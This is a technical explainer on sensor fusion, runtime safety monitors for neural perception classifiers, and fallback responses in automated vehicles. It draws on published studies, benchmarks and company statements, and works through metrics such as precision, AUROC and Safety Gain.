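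Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Its co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras are reasonable for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) quotes him as saying that, for a car that must be much safer than a human, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He gives the example of a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar detected a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely capture. Waymo also processes each sensor's data separately before combining them, so one sensor can supply evidence when another fails. Waymo and Tesla both have a commercial interest in the designs they already use.

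Engineers can answer Musk's question if they know how often each sensor fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person is in the car's path. Lidar detects people 95% of the time, and both lidar and the camera falsely report a person 1% of the time. Lidar now reports a person and the camera does not. If the camera misses 2% of people by day, the probability that someone is there is only about 2%. If it misses half of them at night, the probability is about 33%, and the car should brake. This calculation assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, but it shows that a disagreement can be useful information and that the car doesn't always have to trust the same sensor.

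Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of this ambiguity. Futurism noted at the time that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported fully autonomous driving on a growing network of freeways. Combining sensors therefore did not prevent highway driving, but this does not show that combining them is safer there than using cameras alone.

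Darkness is a problem for Tesla's argument that cameras are sufficient. In October 2026 Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) argues that lidar would solve this. Lidar would help because it supplies its own light, but beams 0.2 degrees apart produce lines of points about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so only one or two lines might hit a kitten at that distance. Better software might also find more detail in dark images. Still, Musk's explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that the cameras already provide enough information for driving at any hour. US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility.

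The Apollo tests partly support both sides. The table gives the average number of safety violations caused by the fault in simulation runs with 100 scenarios.

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned from its intended direction | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted from its intended position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo coped well with a misaligned camera, and mist on the lens caused only 0.2 violations, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the lidar. This is the protection that Waymo describes. But a misaligned lidar caused violations in almost every scenario, so Apollo in effect relied on the faulty lidar over the working camera. Tian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find harmful versions of each fault, so the figures do not measure how often such faults cause danger on the road. They did not test Apollo without lidar, and a camera-only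 version might have done worse.

The simulations of blocked sensors by Kumar and colleagues allow that comparison for another network. Even with most lidar points missing, the combined detector did much better than a clean camera alone. However, missing points may be easier to handle than misaligned ones because they do not put objects in the wrong place.

Waymo's argument depends on the sensors failing at different times. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes one subsystem with cameras and another with radar and lidar. It treats their failures as independent, so that the probability of both failing is the product of their individual failure probabilities. That assumption is too optimistic. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, the networks' errors became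 less correlated but were still not independent. Real lidar and cameras differ more than two views of a digit do, but some conditions affect both.

Strong light overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar's receiver. Tian and colleagues found that violations became much more frequent when it hit both sensors. They then repeated some of the simulated violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of road users. With a bright light aimed at both sensors, 92% of these violations occurred again, compared with about 60% when the camera lens was partly covered.

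*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failures it covers rather than by its size. By that standard, lidar and radar add the most in darkness and when a camera is dirty or misses an object. They add less when the camera has detected an object but the classifier mislabels it. Lidar may not classify an overturned truck correctly either, but it can show that something solid is blocking the lane.

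## How many errors do monitors catch?

A monitor can miss an error by accepting a wrong label, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. A stricter threshold reduces missed errors but causes more false alarms, so one rate is not much use without the other.

### Recall, precision and rare errors

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 objects and gets 2% of them wrong. Its monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct labels.

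| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct labels | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All labels | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of errors the monitor catches, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, here 160 out of 650, or about 25%. Three in four alarms are false because there are 49 correct labels for every wrong one. The monitor is still useful, since only 0.4% of the labels it accepts are wrong, compared with 2% of all labels.

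For an error rate *e*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *a*, the general formula is

precision = re / [re + a(1 − e)]

If fog raises the error rate to 20% and the monitor works as well as before, precision rises to 80%, but the number of missed errors rises from 40 to 400. On a test set where the classifier gets half the labels wrong, the same monitor would have a precision of 94%. Many benchmarks contain a much larger share of errors than a car normally meets, so high precision on a benchmark does not guarantee few false alarms on the road.

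AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a wrong label a higher alarm score than a correct one. It avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the error rate. It doesn't depend on the threshold either, so it is convenient for comparing monitors, but a car has to use one threshold. Researchers therefore often report recall at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct labels, which gives the 5% false alarm rate of the example. That rate is high for a car, because one that classifies 20 objects in each of ten frames a second would get about ten false alarms every second.

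### What the surveys found

The 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues covers five questions a developer has to answer: which threats the monitor should handle, how its requirements follow from the safety goals, how it detects errors, how the system reacts and how to evaluate the result. They found that most research concentrates on detection, but they decline to rank the detection methods because researchers evaluate them differently and get conflicting results, for example on the best layer to monitor.

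Ferreira and colleagues also criticise the usual requirement that monitors detect every error, since some errors, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, may not change what the car does. They cite work by Dreossi and co-authors in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They suggest using such information to build monitors for the situations in which an error could cause harm, but they found no monitor designed this way.

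Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitors that work alongside a network without changing it. Researchers tested ten of them on collections of small images, such as handwritten digits, everyday objects or cropped traffic signs, and the other six on recorded or simulated driving scenes. None of the listed tests took place in a moving vehicle. This matters because results from stored images can be too optimistic. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Haq and co-authors in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

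Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every safety concern, because checks of the image, the internal activity and the output have different weaknesses. They recommend combining several types of monitor.

Of the 16 monitors in their list, ten are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs of some kind, and only three to detect wrong labels or missed objects in general.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong labels?

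Guérin and colleagues argue that most of this research should aim to detect the network's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. They define a network's *scope* as the set of inputs it labels correctly. An ideal monitor rejects every input outside the scope and none inside it. A detector of unfamiliar inputs reduces availability when it rejects unfamiliar images that the network labels correctly, and it reduces safety when it accepts familiar images that the network labels wrongly.

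To measure the difference, they used three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with 100 classes) and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with novel classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial inputs. Testing two networks on each of the 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios.

The first experiment simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the known origin of each image. On novel classes, the detector's median recall of classification errors was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors. Its recall was lower still for altered images and adversarial inputs. Every alarm on a novel class was correct, because the network has no correct label for such a class. Precision was considerably lower for the other shifts, because the network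 still labelled many of the changed images correctly.

Recall depends heavily on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a network mislabels 700 of 10,000 familiar images, and the test adds 10,000 images of novel classes. A perfect detector of novel classes catches all 10,000 errors on those images but misses the 700 errors on familiar images, so its recall is 93%. If the test adds only 100 images of novel classes, recall drops to 12.5%. Cars usually encounter far more familiar objects than novel ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss most errors on an ordinary drive.

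Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall at catching errors, but not at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is the more common test, so a developer who relies on it could pick the wrong monitor.

One of the networks tested misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these images often produced unusual activity, which stretched the boxes. Building the box monitor without these images raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

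### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

It is not always clear whether a classifier's label should count as correct. If a failing camera produces a black image, the classifier might still output "pedestrian" when a pedestrian happens to be there. Counting that label as correct would penalise a monitor for rejecting it, even though nothing in the image supports it. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, therefore treat badly corrupted images as a separate category, in which any label may be inaccurate. Guérin and colleagues also accept that the right label can be unclear, and ask whether one of their heavily brightened pictures of a dog should still be labelled as a dog.

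For novel classes the two targets agree, because any label would be wrong.

Another argument is that developers cannot test every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues point out in *Monitizer* (2024) that a proof of robustness to small changes in known images does not cover a billboard with an elephant on it. They conclude that the system should at least recognise such an input as unfamiliar and treat its label as unreliable, even when the network's confidence is high. On this view, a correct label for an unfamiliar object may be luck, so the car should not depend on it.

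However, a classifier may not contain the information needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If the dog shares some features with trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck, and monitors that check for uncertainty or unusual features may accept the label.

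In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The dogs produced much the same features as the cats, and a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In a test of four networks trained on ImageNet, a separate linear classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar features on the harder datasets, even though it was trained on examples of both, an advantage no real monitor would have. Choosing the most useful features for one kind of unfamiliar image improved detection of that kind but made detection of others worse. Larger networks, ensembles and training with examples of unfamiliar images did not solve the underlying problem.

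This criticism concerns the method, whereas Guérin and colleagues object to the target. Together, the two criticisms suggest using the classifier's own activity and outputs to detect its errors, and an independent check of the image to detect unfamiliar inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes evaluating both tasks jointly and finds that using two separate scores makes a classifier substantially more reliable than using one. Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs helped a lot when those inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. The small gain on similar inputs is discouraging for driving, where an unfamiliar vehicle may look much like a familiar one.

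### Why benchmarks disagree

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues was an early sign that published results might not carry over to new tests. It compared a monitor that rebuilds the image, a box monitor and ODIN, which adjusts the confidence score, on 79 test sets made from German and Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The sets covered novel classes, noise, ruined images, distribution shifts and adversarial inputs.

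Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes all four outcomes into account. With *C* errors caught, *M* missed, *F* false alarms and *A* correct labels accepted, it is

MCC = (CA − FM) / √[(C + F)(C + M)(A + F)(A + M)]

A monitor that is always right scores 1, one that guesses randomly scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The monitor in the example with 10,000 labels would score 0.43.

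The three monitors were on the whole no more accurate than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With German signs as the familiar images and Belgian signs as the novel ones, the box monitor scored highest, at 0.23. It caught about 90% of the Belgian images but also rejected 61% of the German ones. Results varied widely even for similar shifts. The monitor that rebuilds images scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy simulated snow and −0.28 in dense simulated fog.

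The monitors also worsened classification of ordinary images. On German signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone but only 0.50 to 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its labels.

These results come from monitors available in 2021, tested on LeNet, a very small network with about 100,000 parameters, so they are not a fair measure of later monitors. The researchers also set every threshold using only familiar images, while ODIN's developers had used unfamiliar ones too. The stricter method was more realistic, but it may have contributed to the poor scores.

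In later comparisons, too, a monitor's rank depended on the test. Azeem and colleagues applied 19 monitors to a network trained on handwritten digits and measured how well they detected several kinds of changed or unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for four of them. GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients, and KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis distance | Energy | Maximum softmax |
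|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Digits with changed contrast | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| KMNIST | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

GradNorm detected noise better than any other monitor, but it gave every inverted image a lower alarm score than every ordinary one. If the score were reversed, the monitor would detect inverted images perfectly but be nearly useless for noise, so an engineer would have to know in advance which change to expect.

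*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) finds that monitor rankings change across datasets, network designs and training methods. It proposes using measurements of the network's features to predict a shortlist of suitable monitors, without any examples of unfamiliar images.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, in careful evaluations, complicated monitoring scores rarely beat simple ones, such as maximum softmax probability, at detecting wrong labels. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting. A simple score that outperforms complicated ones can still miss many errors.

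### Setting a threshold for unknown threats

A high AUROC means a good threshold may exist, but an engineer still has to find it before the car meets the conditions the monitor is meant to handle. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much choosing the threshold in advance matters. They combined three sets of small images, two networks and four types of monitor to get 24 monitors, and exposed each to nine threats: three sets of novel classes, three image changes and three adversarial attacks. Each monitor had to reject the network's wrong labels.

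For each threat, they chose the threshold using four different collections of images:

- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test;
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

The researchers used two rules to choose the best threshold on each collection. The first maximized the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. In early experiments, this rule set the threshold so strictly that the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases, so they balanced the numbers of correct and wrong labels. The second rule maximized the *g-mean*, √[R(1 − a)], where *a* is the false alarm rate. The monitor with 80% recall and 5% false alarms has a g-mean of 0.87. Balanced F1 generally led to higher recall than the g-mean, but also to more false alarms.

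Thresholds were best when the engineer had examples of the actual threat. Tests that tune and evaluate a monitor on the same kind of images therefore overestimate how well it handles unforeseen threats. If developers had good examples of a threat, they could also add them to the classifier's training data.

Examples of other threats did not help overall. When the coming threat was unknown, the best choice was to use only familiar images and maximise the g-mean. Adding the eight other threats lowered the g-mean on the test images and made no significant difference to F1. Even adding the actual threat along with the other eight brought no significant benefit, because the others diluted its influence.

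Dang and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Some threats cause errors without changing the image much, while others change it a lot but leave the label correct. Mixing them spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong labels, which makes it harder to find a threshold that suits any one threat. The researchers suggest trying narrower groups of related threats. For a car, this could mean using several kinds of fog to prepare for an unfamiliar one, without adding unrelated attacks and random noise. They did not test whether this works.

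### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined monitors with different targets in a comparison from aviation. They used a small detector, YOLOv5-n, to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The detector missed the runway or drew a false or badly placed box in 20.2% of the test images, and each of these images counted as an error.

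The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operational design domain. An image monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges with those of the training images. A box monitor checked the detector's logits for each detected runway. The percentages in the table are derived from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were right |
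|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Box | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught almost as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. But the combination rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The box monitor alone reduced it to 18.1% while rejecting just 11% of the images.

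On these images, the design-domain and image monitors were barely better than random rejection at catching errors. This is only partly a failure, because the design-domain monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the permitted approach even if the detector finds the runway. The result supports the argument that unfamiliar conditions are a poor indicator of errors.

The researchers then damaged the test images with five types of corruption at three levels of severity. The image monitor was much more useful on these images. In cells with two figures, the first is the share of errors caught and the second is the share of correct results rejected.

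| Test images | Detector's error rate | Image monitor | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Densest fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strongest noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The results for strong noise are the best evidence here for checking the image independently. The detector was wrong in 82% of cases, so rejecting everything was reasonable. The box monitor did worse than random rejection, probably because it examines only the runways the detector has found and has nothing to check when the detector finds none.

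The image monitor rejected nearly all images with the densest fog, although the detector was still right in 71% of them. The monitor was reacting to the fog itself and hardly distinguished correct results from wrong ones. Frosted blur almost doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected few of the blurred images, presumably because its four measurements had not changed enough.

These percentages come from one small detector, one class of object and mostly simple monitors, so they can't be used to estimate how a car's monitors would perform. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such conditions are rare. That argument is weaker for a car that regularly drives in fog. They also conclude that although combining monitors helps, the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

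## What can the car do after an alarm?

An alarm helps only if the car can respond in time. Suppose our car is travelling at 50 km/h when a monitor rejects the label of the person 30 metres ahead. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to try anything else before it must brake. If the alarm concerns a dirty camera on an empty road, the car has much longer. Some responses take milliseconds and hardly disturb the journey, while others need a person's attention or end the trip.

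### Correcting the classification

The quickest response is to replace an uncertain label with a broader one, which takes almost no time and needs no new data. In an example from *Confident AI* (2022), a classifier whose confidence in "Toyota sedan" is too low falls back to "car", which still rules out motorcycles, buses and trucks. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) arranges the classes in a tree so that the classifier can use a less specific class when it is uncertain. If the outputs are 0.50 for truck, 0.45 for car and 0.05 for pole, neither "truck" nor "car" passes a threshold of 0.9, but "vehicle" does, with 0.95.

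A broader class is useful only if the planner can act on it. The planner can handle a car and a truck in much the same way, but the narrowest class that covers both a pedestrian and a pole is something like "object", so the planner would have to assume that the object might be a person.

The car can also try to restore the image and classify it again. Ferreira and colleagues list methods for removing haze, noise and water drops, correcting the exposure and filling in damaged areas. To choose a method, the car has to identify what is wrong with the image. Filling in a damaged area is especially risky, because a network may generate plausible empty road where a pedestrian was standing. For adversarial inputs, Al-Afandi and Horvath developed a method that rules out the class the classifier chose and tries to recover the original class. Nobody knows yet whether similar methods would work for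 other causes of error.

A backup sensor that is already running can supply data immediately. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using a higher-resolution sensor for just the doubtful part of the scene, since using it everywhere could take too much time or energy. But the car must be able to identify which sensor is unreliable, and the backup must record the missing information.

### Slowing down

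The car can slow down without knowing much about what went wrong, and slowing down gives it more time for every other response. At 30 km/h, our car would need only about 4 metres to stop, so it would have 3.1 seconds to decide instead of 1.3. It can brake gently while it waits for more frames, and a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites proposals for cars that keep driving within a restricted operational design domain when their abilities are reduced, for example more slowly in freezing conditions. But driving more slowly doesn't correct a wrong label. If the classifier still labels a person "pole" when they step into the road, something else has to make the car stop.

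### Why a simpler controller is hard to build

Ferreira and colleagues describe the neural simplex architecture, designed by Phan and co-authors. A neural network normally controls the system, and a simpler, safe controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) aims to make collision avoidance verifiable despite faults in obstacle detection.

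However, even a simple controller has to know what is on the road. If it uses the same classifier as the main system, both will treat the person as a pole. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor detects both but cannot tell them apart, and a car that stopped for every object would make little progress. A camera image shows the difference, but recognizing it takes a neural network, which the simpler controller was supposed to avoid.

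### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that combines several responses. Different neural networks each list the objects around the car. A Function Monitor compares the lists within a zone whose size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the lists differ too much on an object's class, distance or size, the monitor raises an alarm, and a voting step drops the network whose output differs from the majority. An Anomaly Monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to check whether the camera image contains anything unlike the training data.

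After an alarm from the Anomaly Monitor, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback that uses no neural networks. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car could then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If it cannot resolve the problem, staff in a control centre can change its driving mode, stop it, drive it remotely or send somebody to help.

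Such rules are much easier to check than a neural network, but they are crude. A lamp post is also roughly a cylinder, so the car might brake for posts. A person lying in the road may not fit the pedestrian shape.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately, using a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network gave it no vehicle label, and the car made an emergency stop. The monitor could detect the disagreement but not settle it, because two networks that disagree can't form a majority. In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor raised an alarm, and the car stopped and saved the data. After the researchers retrained the network on these data, it recognised the person in the same scenario and the monitor raised no alarm.

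This initial evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no rates of missed errors or false alarms. It also did not test the switch to the fallback. The monitors can trigger a stop in a car park, but nobody has yet shown that the car can keep driving safely on its lidar rules.

### Handing over to a driver

A car with Level 3 automation can ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. Zhang and co-authors analysed 520 cases from earlier research and found that the mean takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, so ours would reach the person 30 metres ahead before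 a typical driver reacted.

Some drivers need much longer than average to take over. In an experiment by Melcher and co-authors, the median was 3.5 seconds but the slowest driver needed 6.7. Körber and co-authors found that young drivers took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. In data from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may have been faster because they were testing the cars and watching the road.

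Before a driver who has been reading can control the car safely, they have to work out what is happening around it as well as reach the brake. Researchers often allow 7 seconds between the request to take over and the point where the system reaches its limit. Gold and co-authors found that drivers given that long were still poorly aware of the situation, and Eriksson and Stanton reported that it may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds.

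At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds. Handover therefore suits problems the car can detect well in advance, such as thickening fog, but not a wrong label at close range. If the request comes very early, though, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The car also needs a fallback for when the driver never responds. According to the automotive information service MarkLines, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to be able to stop the car in that case.

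### Asking a remote operator

A driverless car can contact remote staff instead. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Sending a picture and receiving an answer therefore takes at least 0.3 seconds with a US centre and 0.5 seconds with one abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in the first case and 7 metres in the second. The person also needs time to understand the scene.

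Staff numbers are another limit. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide in February 2026. If each question took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute, but 1,000 cars that each raised one false alarm a minute would generate 1,000 questions a minute.

Remote help is more practical once the car has stopped. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff do not drive the cars (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some could tell a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Seven companies answered Markey's questions, and all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car.

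The operator usually sees the road through the car's own sensors, so a faulty camera can mislead the operator as well as the car. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes when they must suddenly solve a difficult problem after having little to do.

### Why stopping can create a hazard

In standards, a *minimal risk condition* is the stopped state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Kröger and Brettin stress that this is only the least risky state available and may still be unsafe. They consider a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe because other vehicles approach so fast. The hard shoulder is usually the best place to stop on a motorway, and a stop in town is less risky because traffic is slower.

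To reach the shoulder, the car has to find a free space and steer into it, which may require the perception that has just failed. Braking in a straight line needs less information but leaves the car in traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre doesn't count as "minimal risk" if the car performs it without analysing its surroundings. Stopped robotaxis have also blocked traffic and emergency crews, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) document in *When Stopping Fails*.

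Somebody then has to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or drive slowly to a better place. Moving it can make things worse if the remote connection fails halfway or the car is damaged and swerves into the next lane. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations barely cover this stage. They suggest that a car should not drive itself where any stop it could make would be unacceptably dangerous. A motorway section without a shoulder could then fall outside the operational design domain, even if the car drives well there.

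### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Since a response can itself cause harm, counting correct alarms is not enough. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures based on what happens afterwards. Each case receives a safety score and a mission score, which reflects the car's progress on its journey. With *S* as the average safety score and *M* as the average mission score, the measures are:

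Safety Gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

Residual Hazard = S(perfect classifier) − S(with monitor)

Availability Cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

In the simple version for classification, the safety score is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong label and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct label and 1 otherwise. The monitor in the earlier example caught 160 of the 200 errors in 10,000 cases and raised 490 false alarms.

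| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gain | 160 / 10,000 | 0.016 |
| Residual Hazard | 40 / 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Availability Cost | 490 / 10,000 | 0.049 |

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to 0.020, the classifier's error rate without a monitor.

These results assume that every alarm leads to a safe response. If the car responds safely to only 80 of the 160 errors the monitor catches, the Safety Gain drops to 0.008. False alarms can also create new hazards, such as a sudden stop on a motorway. If 98 of the 490 false alarms do so, and each is as dangerous as an accepted error, they outweigh the 80 errors handled safely. The Safety Gain then falls to −0.0018, which means the car would be safer without the monitor.

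Guérin and colleagues used a driving simulator to show how much the scoring matters. In 53 runs with various image faults, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether the detector's boxes were consistent from frame to frame. Any alarm stopped the car.

| What the scores measure | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
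| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor performed well when judged on individual frames, but it prevented only half of the accidents. It also reduced availability by 80%, because a single alarm ended the run. Even this result overstates the monitor's benefit, since the simulated car could stop instantly.

### A monitor with readable rules

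*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) used the same measures to test a monitor that learns fuzzy rules. Each rule links a typical set of conditions to reliable or unreliable detection, and an image can match a rule partially. Trained on 6,127 images from BDD100K, the monitor identified ten sets of conditions and linked two to unreliable detection. One of the two was a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night. Engineers can read such a rule and exclude its conditions from the operational design domain.

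Salvi and colleagues excluded both sets and tested the monitor on images from the remaining conditions. They compared it with other monitors that used the same information about weather, scene and image quality. In the results below, only failing to detect a stopped car ahead counts as an error.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
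| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

The neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous errors, but it raised false alarms on 77% of all images. Rejecting images at random at that rate would have caught about 77% of the errors, so the network's advantage was small.

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms but caught none of the dangerous errors. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety without reducing availability, but these figures support only the claim about availability. They also argue, reasonably, that little danger remained after they had excluded the worst conditions. A hazard of 0.005 in roughly 2,300 images is about 11 errors, too few to rank the monitors reliably. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should also add up to the same total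 for every monitor tested on the same images, but here the total varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

### Retraining on flagged cases

An alarm can still be useful after the trip. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common industry practice of storing many frames from cars in operation, labelling them later and retraining the network. The labels can come from people, other sensors or other networks. Choosing the frames that raised an alarm concentrates this work on difficult cases, but it leaves out the errors the monitor missed. If the monitor accepts the label "pole" for a person, for example, that frame is not selected. Engineers can help include such errors by adding a random sample of accepted frames and any frames in which a driver had to intervene.

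Retraining can also damage what the network has already learned, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Ferreira and colleagues point to training methods meant to prevent it, particularly when engineers add new classes. The damage may not show in average accuracy. For example, an update that reduces the errors on 10,000 test cases from 200 to 150 may have corrected 90 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. If most of the new errors involve pedestrians at dusk, the car may be more dangerous than before.

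Engineers therefore need to compare the old and new versions of the network case by case and separately for each class and condition, using images not used to train either version. The retrained network in the Connected Dependability Cage recognised the person lying in the car park, but a fair test would use different people, positions and roads.

An update also changes the network's internal activity and confidence scores, so the monitor's old thresholds may no longer fit. Guérin and colleagues warn that a monitor's test results apply only to the classifier and application it was tested on. Engineers therefore have to retest both the classifier and the monitor after each update.

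## When does a wrong classification put people in danger?

A wrong label puts people in danger only if it makes the car do the wrong thing when someone could get hurt. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis from TU Dortmund, argues that judging whether a wrongly classified object will lead to hazardous behaviour requires considering the rest of the car's software and the situation on the road. The danger depends on the classes involved, the car's speed, its distance from the object, how long the error lasts and how the planner responds.

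### Which classes the network confuses

Classifying a pedestrian as a pole is dangerous because the label gives the planner no basis for predicting that the person might step into the road. If the classifier labels a tree as a lamp post, the car behaves almost exactly as it would with the right label, because both objects stand still and the planner has to avoid both.

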